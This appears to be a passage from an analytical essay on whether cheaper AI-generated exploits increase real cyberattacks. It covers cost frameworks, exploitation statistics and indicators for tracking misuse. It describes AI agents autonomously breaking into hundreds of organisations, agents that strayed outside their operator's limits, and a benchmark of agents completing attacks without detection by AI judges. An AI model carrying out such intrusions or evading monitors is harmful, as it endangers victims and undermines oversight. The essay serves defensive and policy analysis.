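AI changes the fixed cost that the theory depends on, but not equally for all software. Quantro's median of $2.83 suggests that the cost has almost vanished for many flaws in open-source programs, while Claude Mythos Preview's Windows exploits still cost nearly $2,000 each. In the theory, as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, the attacker no longer has a reason to wait and may use any vulnerability at any time. Allodi and colleagues call this attacker "all-powerful". But besides the API bill, an attacker's fixed cost includes making a new exploit work reliably with their other tools.

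Even an attacker with free exploits might not reach many more victims. If ten exploits work on largely the same unpatched machines, an attacker with all ten can reach few more machines than an attacker with one. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of vulnerabilities that attackers use while the number of victims grows much more slowly.

### A price index for attacks

The profit condition and the work-averse model both concentrate on the cost of the exploit. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, consider the whole attack. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, starts from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. From these and other records they chose seven representative kinds of attack, which they call attack chains:

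- phishing, which tricks people with deceptive messages
- malicious software, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- interception of communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which targets a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which puts malicious code into a web page that other people visit

The framework divides an attack into seven stages. To find the expensive ones, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated the working days and other expenses each stage would require, and the researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

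| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the exploit and malicious software | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses the vulnerability | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |
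| Command and control | Directs the captured machines remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or causes damage | 5 | 17.6% |

These shares are rough because only one or two experts estimated them for each attack. The researchers also chose the attacks for their exceptional impact, so ordinary crime may have a different mix of costs. SolarWinds alone raised the final stage's average share from 11.0% to 17.6%.

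Rodriguez and colleagues propose using the attack chains as a "basket of cyber goods". Just as a statistics office measures inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of purchases, an evaluator would price a set of typical attacks with and without the help of a new model. A "cost differential score" would then summarise how much the model could change the cost of attacking.

The score would depend on the contents of the basket. Suppose a phishing campaign costs $2,000 and a zero-day attack $8,000, and a new model lowers these costs to $1,000 and $7,600. A basket with one of each becomes 14% cheaper, while one with ten phishing campaigns for every zero-day attack becomes 37% cheaper, although the model is the same. An evaluator who follows the index for years also has to decide when to change the basket.

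Rodriguez and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of 50 exercises from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), including one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI mainly offered attackers more speed and scale, but they did not publish a cost differential score. These results are now out of date. The model could issue only 30 commands per exercise, and the models of 2026 complete entire simulated intrusions.

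The difficult stages may have changed too. Gemini succeeded in 40% of the tests of avoiding detection and similar skills, but in only 6.25% of the tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. But in Irregular's later tests, avoiding detection was one of GPT-6 Astra's weak points. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a list of bottlenecks can go out of date quickly.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

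Suppose an attack costs $10,000, including $4,000 for writing the exploit. If AI makes the exploit 99% cheaper, the exploit costs $40 and the whole attack costs $6,040, only about 40% less than before. Even if the exploit were free, the attack would still cost $6,000.

If a stage makes up a share s of an attack's total cost and becomes cheaper by a fraction c, the total falls by s × c. Using the Google experts' averages, cutting the cost of weaponization by 99% would make an attack about 36% cheaper. Cutting the cost of every stage by 90% would make it 90% cheaper, so a tenfold reduction across the whole attack lowers the total much more than a hundredfold reduction in one stage.

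A 40% saving can still determine whether an attack happens. If the $10,000 attack brings in $8,000, the cheaper exploit turns a loss of $2,000 into a profit of $1,960. If it brings in $5,000, it loses money either way. The number of additional attacks depends on how many possible attacks bring in between $6,040 and $10,000. Laboratory tests of exploit writing cannot measure how many there are.

Reusing an exploit makes its price matter even less. If a $4,000 exploit works on 100 victims and the other stages cost $6,000 per victim, the exploit adds only $40 to the cost of each attack. Making it 99% cheaper would save less than 1% of the total cost. The saving matters most to an attacker who needs a new exploit for every target or spends very little on each victim.

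An attack can also fail because the attacker cannot complete one of its stages, however much they spend. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda treats an intrusion as a chain of stages and multiplies the chances of success at each one, so a single impossible stage reduces the chance of the whole intrusion to zero. The post's example is Kimi K3, which did not write a full exploit for any of the 41 Chrome vulnerabilities in ExploitBench.

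lucavauda calls this a wall, but the evidence is weaker than that. If those were 41 independent attempts, the rule of three would allow an average success rate of up to about 7%, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

### Savings for attackers and defenders

The main weakness of the bottleneck argument is that AI may make the other stages cheaper too. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to search a system after a break-in, identify what is valuable and adapt the attack to the victim. Previously, human attackers could afford to do this only for a few rich targets. Using agents would lower the cost and raise the profit per victim. If the profit rises from $10 to $50 per victim, a $500 exploit breaks even after 10 victims instead of 50.

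Carlini and colleagues had already found some evidence for this in 2025. They searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool found just over 300 for $1.50, while a language model found over 600 for roughly $60 to $100. They estimated that a thief would do better with the model if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

Finding blackmail material in the same emails was still too expensive, because only one of the models could do it reliably, and searching the whole collection with it would have cost several thousand dollars. This may change, since GPT-4o mini identified passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had at its launch, at less than a hundredth of the price.

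Some obstacles don't depend on the price of tokens. In another test, a model filled in a transfer on a bank's website for about $3. The real bank asks for a separate confirmation before it pays a new recipient, so a thief would have needed to get past that too. A criminal also has to hide the stolen money and avoid arrest.

AI also lowers defenders' costs, and the defender has a large advantage with smart contracts. A developer can run the same kind of agent on a new contract for about $1.22 before anyone puts money into it. The attacker's cost was $1,738 per flaw, because nearly all the scanned contracts yielded nothing. Developers of other software have a similar advantage, since they know which code to protect and can check it before release.

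After a break-in, the defender's costs can be far higher than the attacker's. lucavauda, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI used three million hours of processor time to investigate its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Outside experts valued the computing at $4 million to $15 million. lucavauda compares a middle estimate of $7 million with the $20,000 search of OpenBSD and gets a ratio of 350 to 1. The ratio means little because the first sum paid for investigating an intrusion and the second for looking for flaws in a program. But the investigation shows that attempts that cost an attacker little can leave defenders with an enormous number of records to examine.

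Cheaper defence also requires somebody to run the check and repair the code. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one vulnerable contract and found no way to contact the developer of the other. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the browser extensions, only one developer answered. Cheap exploits make it newly profitable to attack small, neglected programs, which are also the least likely to benefit from cheap defence. Any increase in attacks should therefore appear in these programs first. CISA's catalogue is unlikely to record that increase because it focuses on products that federal agencies use.

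## Whether falling costs have been followed by more misuse

Many of the exploits in laboratory tests now cost so little that almost any attacker could afford them. If this cost is a good indicator of misuse, it should fall before attacks increase, and attackers should target the vulnerabilities that AI agents can exploit cheaply more often than others.

The comparison with other vulnerabilities matters because attackers use so few of them. Suppose that attackers exploit 1% of all CVEs. If they also exploit 1% of the CVEs that agents can exploit, an agent's success tells a defender nothing about the risk. If they exploit 5% of those CVEs, a defender who patches them first will stop five times as many attacks per patch. Statisticians call this ratio the lift:

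lift = share of AI-exploitable CVEs that attackers exploit / share of all CVEs that attackers exploit

### Individual vulnerabilities

Quantro Security argues that the vulnerabilities its agents exploited most easily are the ones defenders would ignore if they followed current risk measures. Of the 2,183 CVEs that the agents exploited, 1,933 (89%) were missing from CISA's KEV catalogue, and 73% had an EPSS score below 0.25. According to Quantro, most companies put off patching vulnerabilities that score below that level.

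Neither percentage gives the lift. The other 250 CVEs, which CISA had listed, make up 11.5% of the agents' successes, but one also needs the number of listed CVEs among the 846 that the agents failed to exploit. Quantro's announcement doesn't include it. The table shows what different numbers would mean:

| Listed CVEs among the 846 failures | Share of failures | Share of all 3,029 CVEs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
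| 0 | 0% | 8.3% | 1.39 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 8.9% | 1.28 |
| 97 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 1.00 |
| 200 | 23.6% | 14.9% | 0.77 |

If 97 of the CVEs that the agents failed to exploit were listed, the agents' success would give no information about real attacks. If 200 were listed, attackers would favour the CVEs that the agents could not exploit. The second case is possible because attackers often target commercial products and network devices, which are hard to run in a laboratory.

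The agents succeeded with 72% of the CVEs, so the lift in this set cannot exceed 1.39, whatever the missing number is. A defender who patched only the AI-exploitable CVEs would still have to patch nearly three quarters of the list. The cost of each success might distinguish between CVEs better than success alone. Other researchers could use Quantro's published results to check whether attackers prefer the CVEs that are cheapest to exploit.

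The 89% figure is not specific to AI either. Miggo Security examined more than 24,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software and found that 88% of those with a known exploit were missing from CISA's catalogue. One reason is the catalogue's focus on US federal interests, though runZero notes that these include critical infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 vulnerabilities on its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Attackers may therefore already be using some of Quantro's 1,933 missing CVEs.

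The EPSS figure may even support the opposite conclusion. If attackers exploit 2% of all CVEs in a typical month and EPSS scores are accurate on average, the mean score is 0.02, so at most 8% of CVEs can score 0.25 or higher. In Quantro's results, 27% of the CVEs that the agents exploited scored that high. Under these assumptions, the agents' successes include an unusually large share of CVEs with high EPSS scores, probably because of how Quantro chose the set.

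*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) compared AI exploitation with EPSS directly. Agents attempted 603 CVEs at $1.50 each and exploited about 68% of them, regardless of EPSS or severity score. If EPSS is any guide to what attackers do, this suggests a lift close to 1.

However, the test is a weak measure of how difficult the vulnerabilities were. The agents attacked small web applications rather than the original software. Another agent had built each application around a vulnerable package, with features that made exploitation easier to demonstrate. It failed to produce a working application for 179 CVEs. The attacking agents triggered the vulnerability in 409 of the 424 working applications, so nearly all the failures came from building the target rather than attacking it. Triggering a vulnerability also did not amount to taking control of the application.

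A proper test of prediction would have to start before the attacks, but Quantro's 250 listed CVEs were already in the catalogue when the company made its comparison. *Ties at the Top* (2026), which compares EPSS with severity scores, leaves out CVEs that CISA had already listed on the day of the prediction and counts only later listings as successes. Even then, the date of a listing doesn't show when exploitation began.

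There is no good evidence yet that an agent's ability to exploit a vulnerability helps predict whether attackers will exploit it. Agents can now exploit so many vulnerabilities cheaply that this ability does not distinguish the few that attackers choose.

### Vulnerabilities that AI discovered

Another test of the link is whether attackers exploit the vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. VulnCheck found 1,061 CVEs whose discoverers credited AI assistance, and evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%). It considers this roughly the same as the overall rate of 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and concludes that AI-found vulnerabilities are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

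The two rates measure different things, because VulnCheck calculated the 1.4% by dividing all newly exploited vulnerabilities, including old ones, by the number of new CVEs. About 30% of the newly exploited vulnerabilities were more than a year old. Without them, the rate would be at most about 1%, so attackers may exploit AI-found vulnerabilities somewhat more often than others of the same age. But the rate for AI-found vulnerabilities is based on only 14 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 2.2%. Some of the AI-found vulnerabilities may also have been public for longer than average.

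A higher rate of exploitation among AI-discovered vulnerabilities would not be surprising. Help Net Security reports that half of the vulnerabilities Google believes AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Attackers have reason to prefer such vulnerabilities, however they were found. Google's researchers attribute the higher share among AI discoveries largely to the people running the searches, who direct agents at important systems.

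VulnCheck also tracked the findings from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Of the 23,019 findings Anthropic had reported, VulnCheck traced 126 to published CVEs and found that attackers had exploited one of those. It takes this as a sign that the danger has been exaggerated.

The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. At a rate of 1.3%, one would expect attackers to exploit one or two of 126 CVEs, so a single case is normal. Dividing that one case by all 23,019 findings would be misleading, because attackers cannot read about unpublished findings. Anthropic's public ledger of findings has stayed at its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 had passed their disclosure deadline, so what happened to most of the findings is unknown.

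Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the participating companies' own products instead, mainly comparing these companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the Glasswing companies more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the excluded companies, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change.

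The fall in the exploited share is less impressive than it sounds, because the share drops by 60% if disclosures grow to two and a half times their former number while the number of exploited vulnerabilities stays the same. Mosk found that most of the fall came from zero-days, and suggests that the companies were finding vulnerabilities before attackers did. But if the companies had removed many vulnerabilities that attackers would otherwise have used, one might expect the number exploited to fall too, unless attacks would have increased without the programme.

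The rate is also based on small numbers. Mosk's estimates imply that, before the launch, fewer than seven vulnerabilities a month across all 13 companies were exploited so soon after disclosure. Anthropic chose the companies, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. But the study provides evidence against the common fear that publishing thousands of AI-found vulnerabilities would give attackers a list of new targets. For these companies, more disclosures did not lead to more exploitation within the period studied.

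### The number of exploited vulnerabilities

If cheap exploits lead to more misuse, the total number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit should eventually rise. The counts in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) suggest that it has. As Help Net Security reports, the group recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Over those eight months, the number of new CVEs per month rose from 5,045 to 10,740. VulnCheck's figures look much calmer:

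| | Google | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited in 2025 | 127 | 884 |
| Exploited in 2026 | 141 in eight months | 495 in six months |
| Monthly average in 2025 | 10.6 | 73.7 |
| Monthly average in 2026 | 17.6 | 82.5 |
| Increase in the monthly average | 67% | 12% |

The two counts rose by similar amounts, Google's by about seven vulnerabilities a month and VulnCheck's by about nine. VulnCheck's percentage increase was smaller because its count is much larger. A third of the vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added in 2026 were in content management systems, including many WordPress plugins.

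Google's count may also have grown faster because the extra exploitation involved more serious vulnerabilities. The number that Google rated High Risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, or from 2.3 to 9.4 a month, while the number of others stayed at 8.25 a month. If Google rated vulnerabilities the same way in both years, the whole increase was in High Risk ones.

The periods also differ, since VulnCheck's report ends in June and Google's includes July and August. Using Google's data, AI Central (2026) reports that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, twice the year's monthly average of 11. Without August, the 2026 average would be about 9.4, not much above the 2025 average of 8. One unusual month is weak evidence of a trend, especially since attackers often use several zero-days together.

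VulnCheck's steady count of CVEs exploited within 31 days of publication is harder to reconcile with the increase in Google's count. A rise of a few dozen in exploited serious vulnerabilities may have been offset by a fall among the many minor ones. Google also counts only exploitation found in its own research or in reports it considers reliable, while VulnCheck gathers evidence from many more sources.

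Google's researchers suggest that n-days account for most of the increase, possibly because AI tools help attackers turn patches and public exploit code into working attacks. If the total of 141 includes zero-days, the number of other exploited vulnerabilities rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. AI making exploits for known vulnerabilities cheaper could explain this pattern, but so could attackers having more vulnerabilities to choose from.

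Growth in disclosures could plausibly explain the increase in exploited vulnerabilities. About 48,000 CVEs were published in 2025, and Google's count of 127 exploited vulnerabilities is about 0.26% of that total. The share for 2026 was 0.23%. If attackers exploited a fixed share of new CVEs, the growth in CVEs would explain the whole increase without any change in the cost of an exploit.

In earlier years, however, exploitation did not keep pace with disclosure. Hive Pro's *Global Vulnerability Intelligence Report 2026* counts about 250 exploited CVEs each year from 2021 to 2025, while the number of new CVEs rose by 139%. This makes the 2026 increase in Google's data more notable. It also makes it less convincing that a fixed share of disclosed vulnerabilities gets exploited, though Hive Pro and Google count different sets of vulnerabilities.

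Better detection could also produce a rise in recorded attacks. When companies install more decoy systems or search old records, as Amazon did after the PHP disclosure, they find attacks they would once have missed. But recent counts are usually incomplete. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that its zero-day figures for 2025 might change as past incidents came to light. These two errors shift the counts in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

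Slower patching can increase successful attacks even if attackers do nothing new, because it leaves more systems vulnerable for longer. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* summarises the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. In 31% of those breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from about 20% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%, and the median time to patch rose to 43 days. Most of the breaches also probably happened before the strongest models of 2026 existed.

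Attackers have probably exploited somewhat more vulnerabilities in 2026, including more serious ones. The increase followed the fall in costs, as the theory predicts, but disclosures also surged after costs fell, and one year of data is too little to separate their effects. The increase is also far smaller than the fall in laboratory costs.

### Attacks run with AI agents

The most obvious effect of cheap automation is that one attacker can use the same vulnerability against many more victims. A count of exploited CVEs would miss this. For example, PaperCut, which makes software that organisations use to manage printing, published an advisory on two vulnerabilities on 27 August 2026. According to SC Media, attackers were already exploiting both, so later attacks using them did not raise the count.

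Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI agents to build exploits for the two vulnerabilities. GreyNoise, which tracks attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, followed the attacker's server and reconstructed the campaign. The agents ran on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with OpenAI's Codex as the harness. They compared the software before and after the patch, tested their exploits in their own laboratory, and broke into the first real victim just under four hours after starting.

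The main campaign began the next morning with hundreds of agents. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise eventually counted 440 compromised systems belonging to at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half the systems were in education.

The attacker got much less from most victims than these totals suggest. GreyNoise recorded the following progress:

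| Stage reached | Victims |
|---|---|
| Access to the PaperCut system | 440 |
| Collection of passwords or other credentials | 280 |
| Collection of secrets from the operating system or network | 147 |
| Administrative control of the whole Windows network | 12 |

Only about 3% of the break-ins led to control of a network, but the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the victims, so 3% is not the agents' success rate. That makes it weaker evidence than it seems for the argument that later stages limit an attack once the exploit is cheap. When the agents gained full control, they took between five minutes and a little under two and a half hours. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access.

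The agents were also hard to control. The attacker told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 victims were in those countries. That kind of error could be dangerous for a criminal who depends on a government's tolerance.

It is difficult to say how much of this campaign would have happened without AI. SANS Internet Storm Center's *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (2026) noted that a public exploit for PaperCut was available by the day the main campaign started, so the agents may have saved the attacker only a day of exploit development. They probably helped more by managing hundreds of break-ins at once. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, an account of the same campaign, describes AI assistance throughout, with agents updating files, working through failures and carrying the plan from one session to the next. Without AI, a skilled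 criminal could still have written a program to attack every PaperCut server on the internet, but adapting the attack to each victim would have taken far more labour.

Another campaign needed even less supervision. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from May 2026 in which an agent based on a DeepSeek model attacked servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Unit 42 found no further instructions from the operator after the initial task. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the agent later picked a new kind of target by itself. But the operator had done some work beforehand, including writing custom instructions for finding and attacking servers.

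Both campaigns used vulnerabilities that were already public. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a criminal group built it to get past two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool, and planned to use it on a large scale. The group's mistakes probably prevented it from working properly. In September, the Cairn agents found and used the MONAI Label zero-day. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that attackers have begun to use AI to find new vulnerabilities as well as to exploit known ones.

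None of these accounts includes how much the attacker spent. They show that misuse has followed the fall in costs, but not that lower costs caused it. Two other factors could also explain the misuse. The models had become more capable, and the attacker in both DeepSeek campaigns used an open-weight model, which no seller could withdraw.

### Existing attackers and new ones

Cheaper attacks could increase misuse by letting experienced attackers do more or by bringing in people who could not attack anyone before. The documented cases mostly point to experienced attackers. The PaperCut attacker had a large collection of hacking tools, and GreyNoise had been watching the attacker's server since early July because of attacks on other companies' products. The operator in Unit 42's case knew enough to customise an agent. The criminal group in Google's case was already planning a large-scale attack.

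Studies of criminal forums also give limited support to the idea that AI has made cybercrime accessible to beginners. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examined how forum users had adopted AI tools, and its results agree with an earlier analysis of 160 threads. That analysis found that users mostly tried to adapt mainstream AI products and rarely succeeded in adopting the custom "Dark AI" tools sold to criminals.

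*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorted discussion on Dread, an underground forum, by six stages of fraud. Of more than 1,000 references to AI, only eight concerned carrying out a fraud or extracting the money. Most were about building capability, and among posts on that subject, those about AI attracted no more attention than others. The study concludes that its findings only partly support the belief that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

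This fits the bottleneck argument, but fraud is not the same as breaking into computers. Forum posts are also a poor record of what attackers do, because someone with a profitable agent has good reason not to tell competitors about it. GreyNoise's sensors detected the PaperCut campaign, which a survey of forum posts might have missed.

Researchers also learn about AI use mainly when attackers are careless. The operator of the Cairn agents and the agent in Unit 42's case both left their files open to the internet. Google recognised the zero-day exploit partly from its textbook formatting and an invented severity score. An attacker who removed such traces would look the same as one who didn't use AI.

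Some AI-assisted attacks go undetected, so the known number is a minimum, and it can rise just because researchers get better at recognising them. According to AI Central, the security company CrowdStrike recorded an 89% increase over a year in operations by attackers using AI. It is unclear how much of that increase was real, because the number of such operations that CrowdStrike missed in each year is unknown.

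There is good evidence that AI has increased the scale and speed of some campaigns by experienced attackers. There is also laboratory evidence that agents can do the technical work for beginners, but none of the cases above involves an attacker who clearly could not have carried out the attack without AI.

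## Which indicators can be tracked over time

The known AI-assisted attacks show that misuse is happening, but not how fast it is growing, because nobody knows how many other attacks went unnoticed. An indicator that could show the growth would meet eight criteria:

- Its definition stays the same from year to year.
- Evaluators test every model under comparable conditions.
- The tests are hard enough for results to keep improving.
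- The models did not see the tasks or their solutions in training.
- Readers can tell how large the error is.
- The results come out in time to act on them.
- The publisher has no stake in the result.
- Past data show that the indicator moves with misuse.

The definition of an indicator can easily change between measurements. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measured the length of cyber tasks that models completed with 50% success, using experts' estimates of how long each task takes a person. The institute's later series requires 80% success, which gives shorter task lengths, so joining the two series would understate the growth between them.

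Test conditions change too. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a public benchmark of web vulnerabilities. It had also repaired two of its nine network scenarios since the previous model's release. OpenAI disclosed both facts, but a chart of the scores would not show them.

A test can become too easy within months. *ExploitBench* (2026), the set of browser vulnerabilities for which Kimi K3 wrote no full exploit, came out in May. In September, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. If the claim is right, the test can't measure any further improvement.

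Public tasks may also end up in a model's training data. Kassianik and colleagues, whose defensive test uses old public data, found that some models could answer a substantial share of its questions without tools for searching the logs. Recalling an answer takes few tokens, so contamination can lower the apparent cost of a success as well as raise the success rate.

Published error margins can be too narrow. OpenAI calculates its margins by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and acknowledges that this misses some of the uncertainty from differences between problems. Suppose a model always solves 10 of 20 problems and never solves the other 10. Resampling the attempts gives a success rate of 50% with a margin of error of zero. But if the 20 problems are a random sample from a larger collection, the model's success rate on the whole collection could plausibly be from 27% to 73%.

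### Comparing the candidates

None of the nine candidates meets every criterion.

| Indicator | Main strength | Main weakness | Relation to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Easy to repeat on new models | Reaches 100%; depends on budget and harness | Not shown |
| Dollars per success | Close to what an attacker pays | Mixes seller's prices with capability | Not shown |
| Tokens per success | Unaffected by price changes | Tokens differ between models | Not shown |
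| Time horizon | Covers tasks of very different difficulty | Needs ever longer tasks | Not shown |
| Open-weight lag | Compares models on the same tasks | Varies between kinds of task | Plausible |
| Time to exploit | Records real attacks | Depends on start date, end date and truncation | Direct, but not specific to AI |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | Records real attacks over many years | Depends on catalogue and detection | Direct, but not specific to AI |
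| Confirmed AI-assisted attacks | Counts the misuse itself | Misses an unknown number of attacks | Direct |
| Market prices | Come from people who know the trade | Mostly offers; reflect demand and secrecy | Not shown |

Success rate and cost are most informative at different times. Before any attack succeeds, evaluators cannot report what a successful one costs. Once models succeed every time, success rate no longer distinguishes them, but cost still can. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time on the Zero Energy range, at costs of $429 and $168 respectively. Evaluators should therefore publish both figures from the start.

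A time horizon has no upper limit, but evaluators must add longer tasks to measure longer horizons, and those tasks take longer to time. Mythos Preview has already solved the longest tasks in AISI's suite.

The open-weight lag is less sensitive to changes of method, because the evaluator gives both models the same tasks. It is also plausibly linked to misuse, since the PaperCut and Langflow attackers both used models that no seller could withdraw. However, the lag depends on the task, as the results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 showed, so separate lags for short tasks and long operations would be more useful than one average.

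The best candidate among the records of real attacks is a count of the vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication, such as VulnCheck's, which has hardly changed since 2024. A rise would be a warning, though it would not show that AI was the cause.

A security company's count of confirmed AI-assisted attacks depends partly on its investigators' skill. To reduce that dependence, the company could keep some of its decoy systems unchanged and apply the same test for AI use every year. The share of attacks that met the test would then be comparable over time, unless attackers learned to hide the signs of AI use.

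### Exploit brokers and bug bounties

Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who write them and sell them to institutional clients. If AI makes exploits cheaper to produce, brokers might pay less for them. *Edge Under Siege*, from Trend Micro's business-security unit TrendAI, compares offers from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that TrendAI itself runs.

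| Target | Crowdfense's offer | Pwn2Own prize |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by its owner | $5 million to $7 million | $150,000 to $250,000 (any phone) |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $85,000 to $200,000 (any browser) |
| Windows, from an ordinary account to full control | $100,000 | $30,000 to $90,000 |
| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000 to $25,000 |

The contest's organisers report each flaw to the product's maker, who fixes it, while a broker pays for an exploit that stays secret. Crowdfense offers at least 20 times the contest prize for an iPhone exploit, but at most slightly more than three times the prize for a Windows one. Contest exploits may be less complete, which could explain part of the difference, but most of it probably reflects what clients will pay for secret access to a particular person's phone.

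Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet device remotely, although attackers have used a single exploit of this kind against hundreds of victims. TrendAI concludes that such exploits are underpriced. The price may also be low because they are cheaper to write, and the price alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Prices for phone exploits have risen. According to Security Affairs, the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $3 million in 2019 for an exploit that takes over an Android phone or iPhone without any action by its owner. It now offers up to $5 million for Android and $7 million for the iPhone. ForkLog attributes the higher prices to competition from richer brokers and to faster updates by Apple and Google, which shorten an exploit's useful life. Each exploit is worth less if it works for a shorter time, but a client who wants access all year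 has to buy more of them. Phones may also have become harder to break into. An index based on these offers would have roughly doubled, but it wouldn't show how much of the rise came from the cost of writing an exploit.

The published lists are also poor evidence for 2026. The Crowdfense prices that TrendAI collected in April 2026 were from 2024. TrendAI includes another broker's list, Zerodium's, only as a historical reference. TrendAI's own bounty programme, the Zero Day Initiative, publishes no fixed prices. A list that a broker rarely updates cannot show whether costs changed between updates.

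Even current broker price lists show offers, not completed sales. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation, ranks leaked documents, such as a €960,000 invoice from the spyware company HackingTeam to Sudan, as far stronger evidence than brokers' lists and forum advertisements. One advertisement listed an exploit for Fortinet's software at $30,000. A seller who could get the $100,000 offered by the broker Crowdfense would be unlikely to ask for $30,000, so the two exploits probably differ in quality, or one of the prices is not real.

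Brokers do not normally reveal whether anyone accepted an offer, so their lists of offers cannot establish either of Schechter's bounds on the cost to break a product.

Bug bounties are real payments, but the buyer sets the amount. When pricing a flaw, the Zero Day Initiative considers how widely people use the product, how severe the flaw is, and whether the default settings expose it. Bounties may not fall when flaws become cheaper to find. The cURL project closed its programme instead of lowering its bounties, which left no price to track.

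Comparing an old offer with a new laboratory cost can produce a large but meaningless ratio. Live in the Future's *Zero-Day Exploits Used to Cost $2.5 Million. AI Finds Them for $50* divides Zerodium's top offer by the cost of the successful OpenBSD run and gets a 50,000-fold fall. But Zerodium's offer was for a finished exploit that takes over an Android phone and keeps control of it, while the $50 run found a flaw that crashes a different system. Using the full search cost of almost $20,000 would reduce the ratio to about 125, but the two products would still be different.

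A change in relative prices would be more informative. If brokers cut their offers for exploits in the kinds of software that AI agents attack well, but kept paying the same for others, a likely reason would be that those exploits had become cheaper to produce.

### Building a comparable series

A better time series starts with tasks that the evaluator keeps secret, as AISI does with its high-risk tasks. Outsiders cannot check secret tasks, but the evaluator can publish them once it stops using them.

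The evaluator then chooses a fixed reliability, such as an 80% chance of success on each task, and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent runs, five runs give it an 83% chance of at least one success, so the evaluator records the cost of five runs. The chosen reliability has to stay the same from year to year because changing it would change the cost.

The series should follow the cheapest model that meets the standard, because attackers don't have to buy the newest or best one. *StealthBench* (2026) tested whether agents could complete an attack task without conspicuous behaviour, as judged by a panel of three AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 did this most often, at $1.08 per success, but the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $0.54 per success. A newer model can also perform worse than an older one. In *ExploitGym*, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 vulnerabilities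 and the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15, partly because Opus 4.7 often classified a flaw as unexploitable early on.

Attackers may not have access to some of the cheapest models, so an evaluator could publish one cost series for all models, one for models on public sale and one for open-weight models. The open-weight lag for a task at a given cost would be the time between the all-model series reaching that cost and the open-weight series reaching it.

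Evaluators also need to test each model at several budgets and settings, because a single setting can give a badly misleading score and cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which concerns performance on unfamiliar video games, is a good example of reporting because it gives both score and cost for six levels of reasoning effort on two harnesses. On the standard harness, the highest effort gave the best score (62.7%) at the lowest cost ($26,098). With no reasoning effort, the model scored 35.2% and cost $49,791. The other harness raised the score at the highest effort to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third.

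Such testing need not be expensive. The StealthBench evaluation of eight models took 771 runs and cost $345.42, including the judging. Testing long intrusions costs much more per run, $85 to $429 at AISI, but a government institute can afford that.

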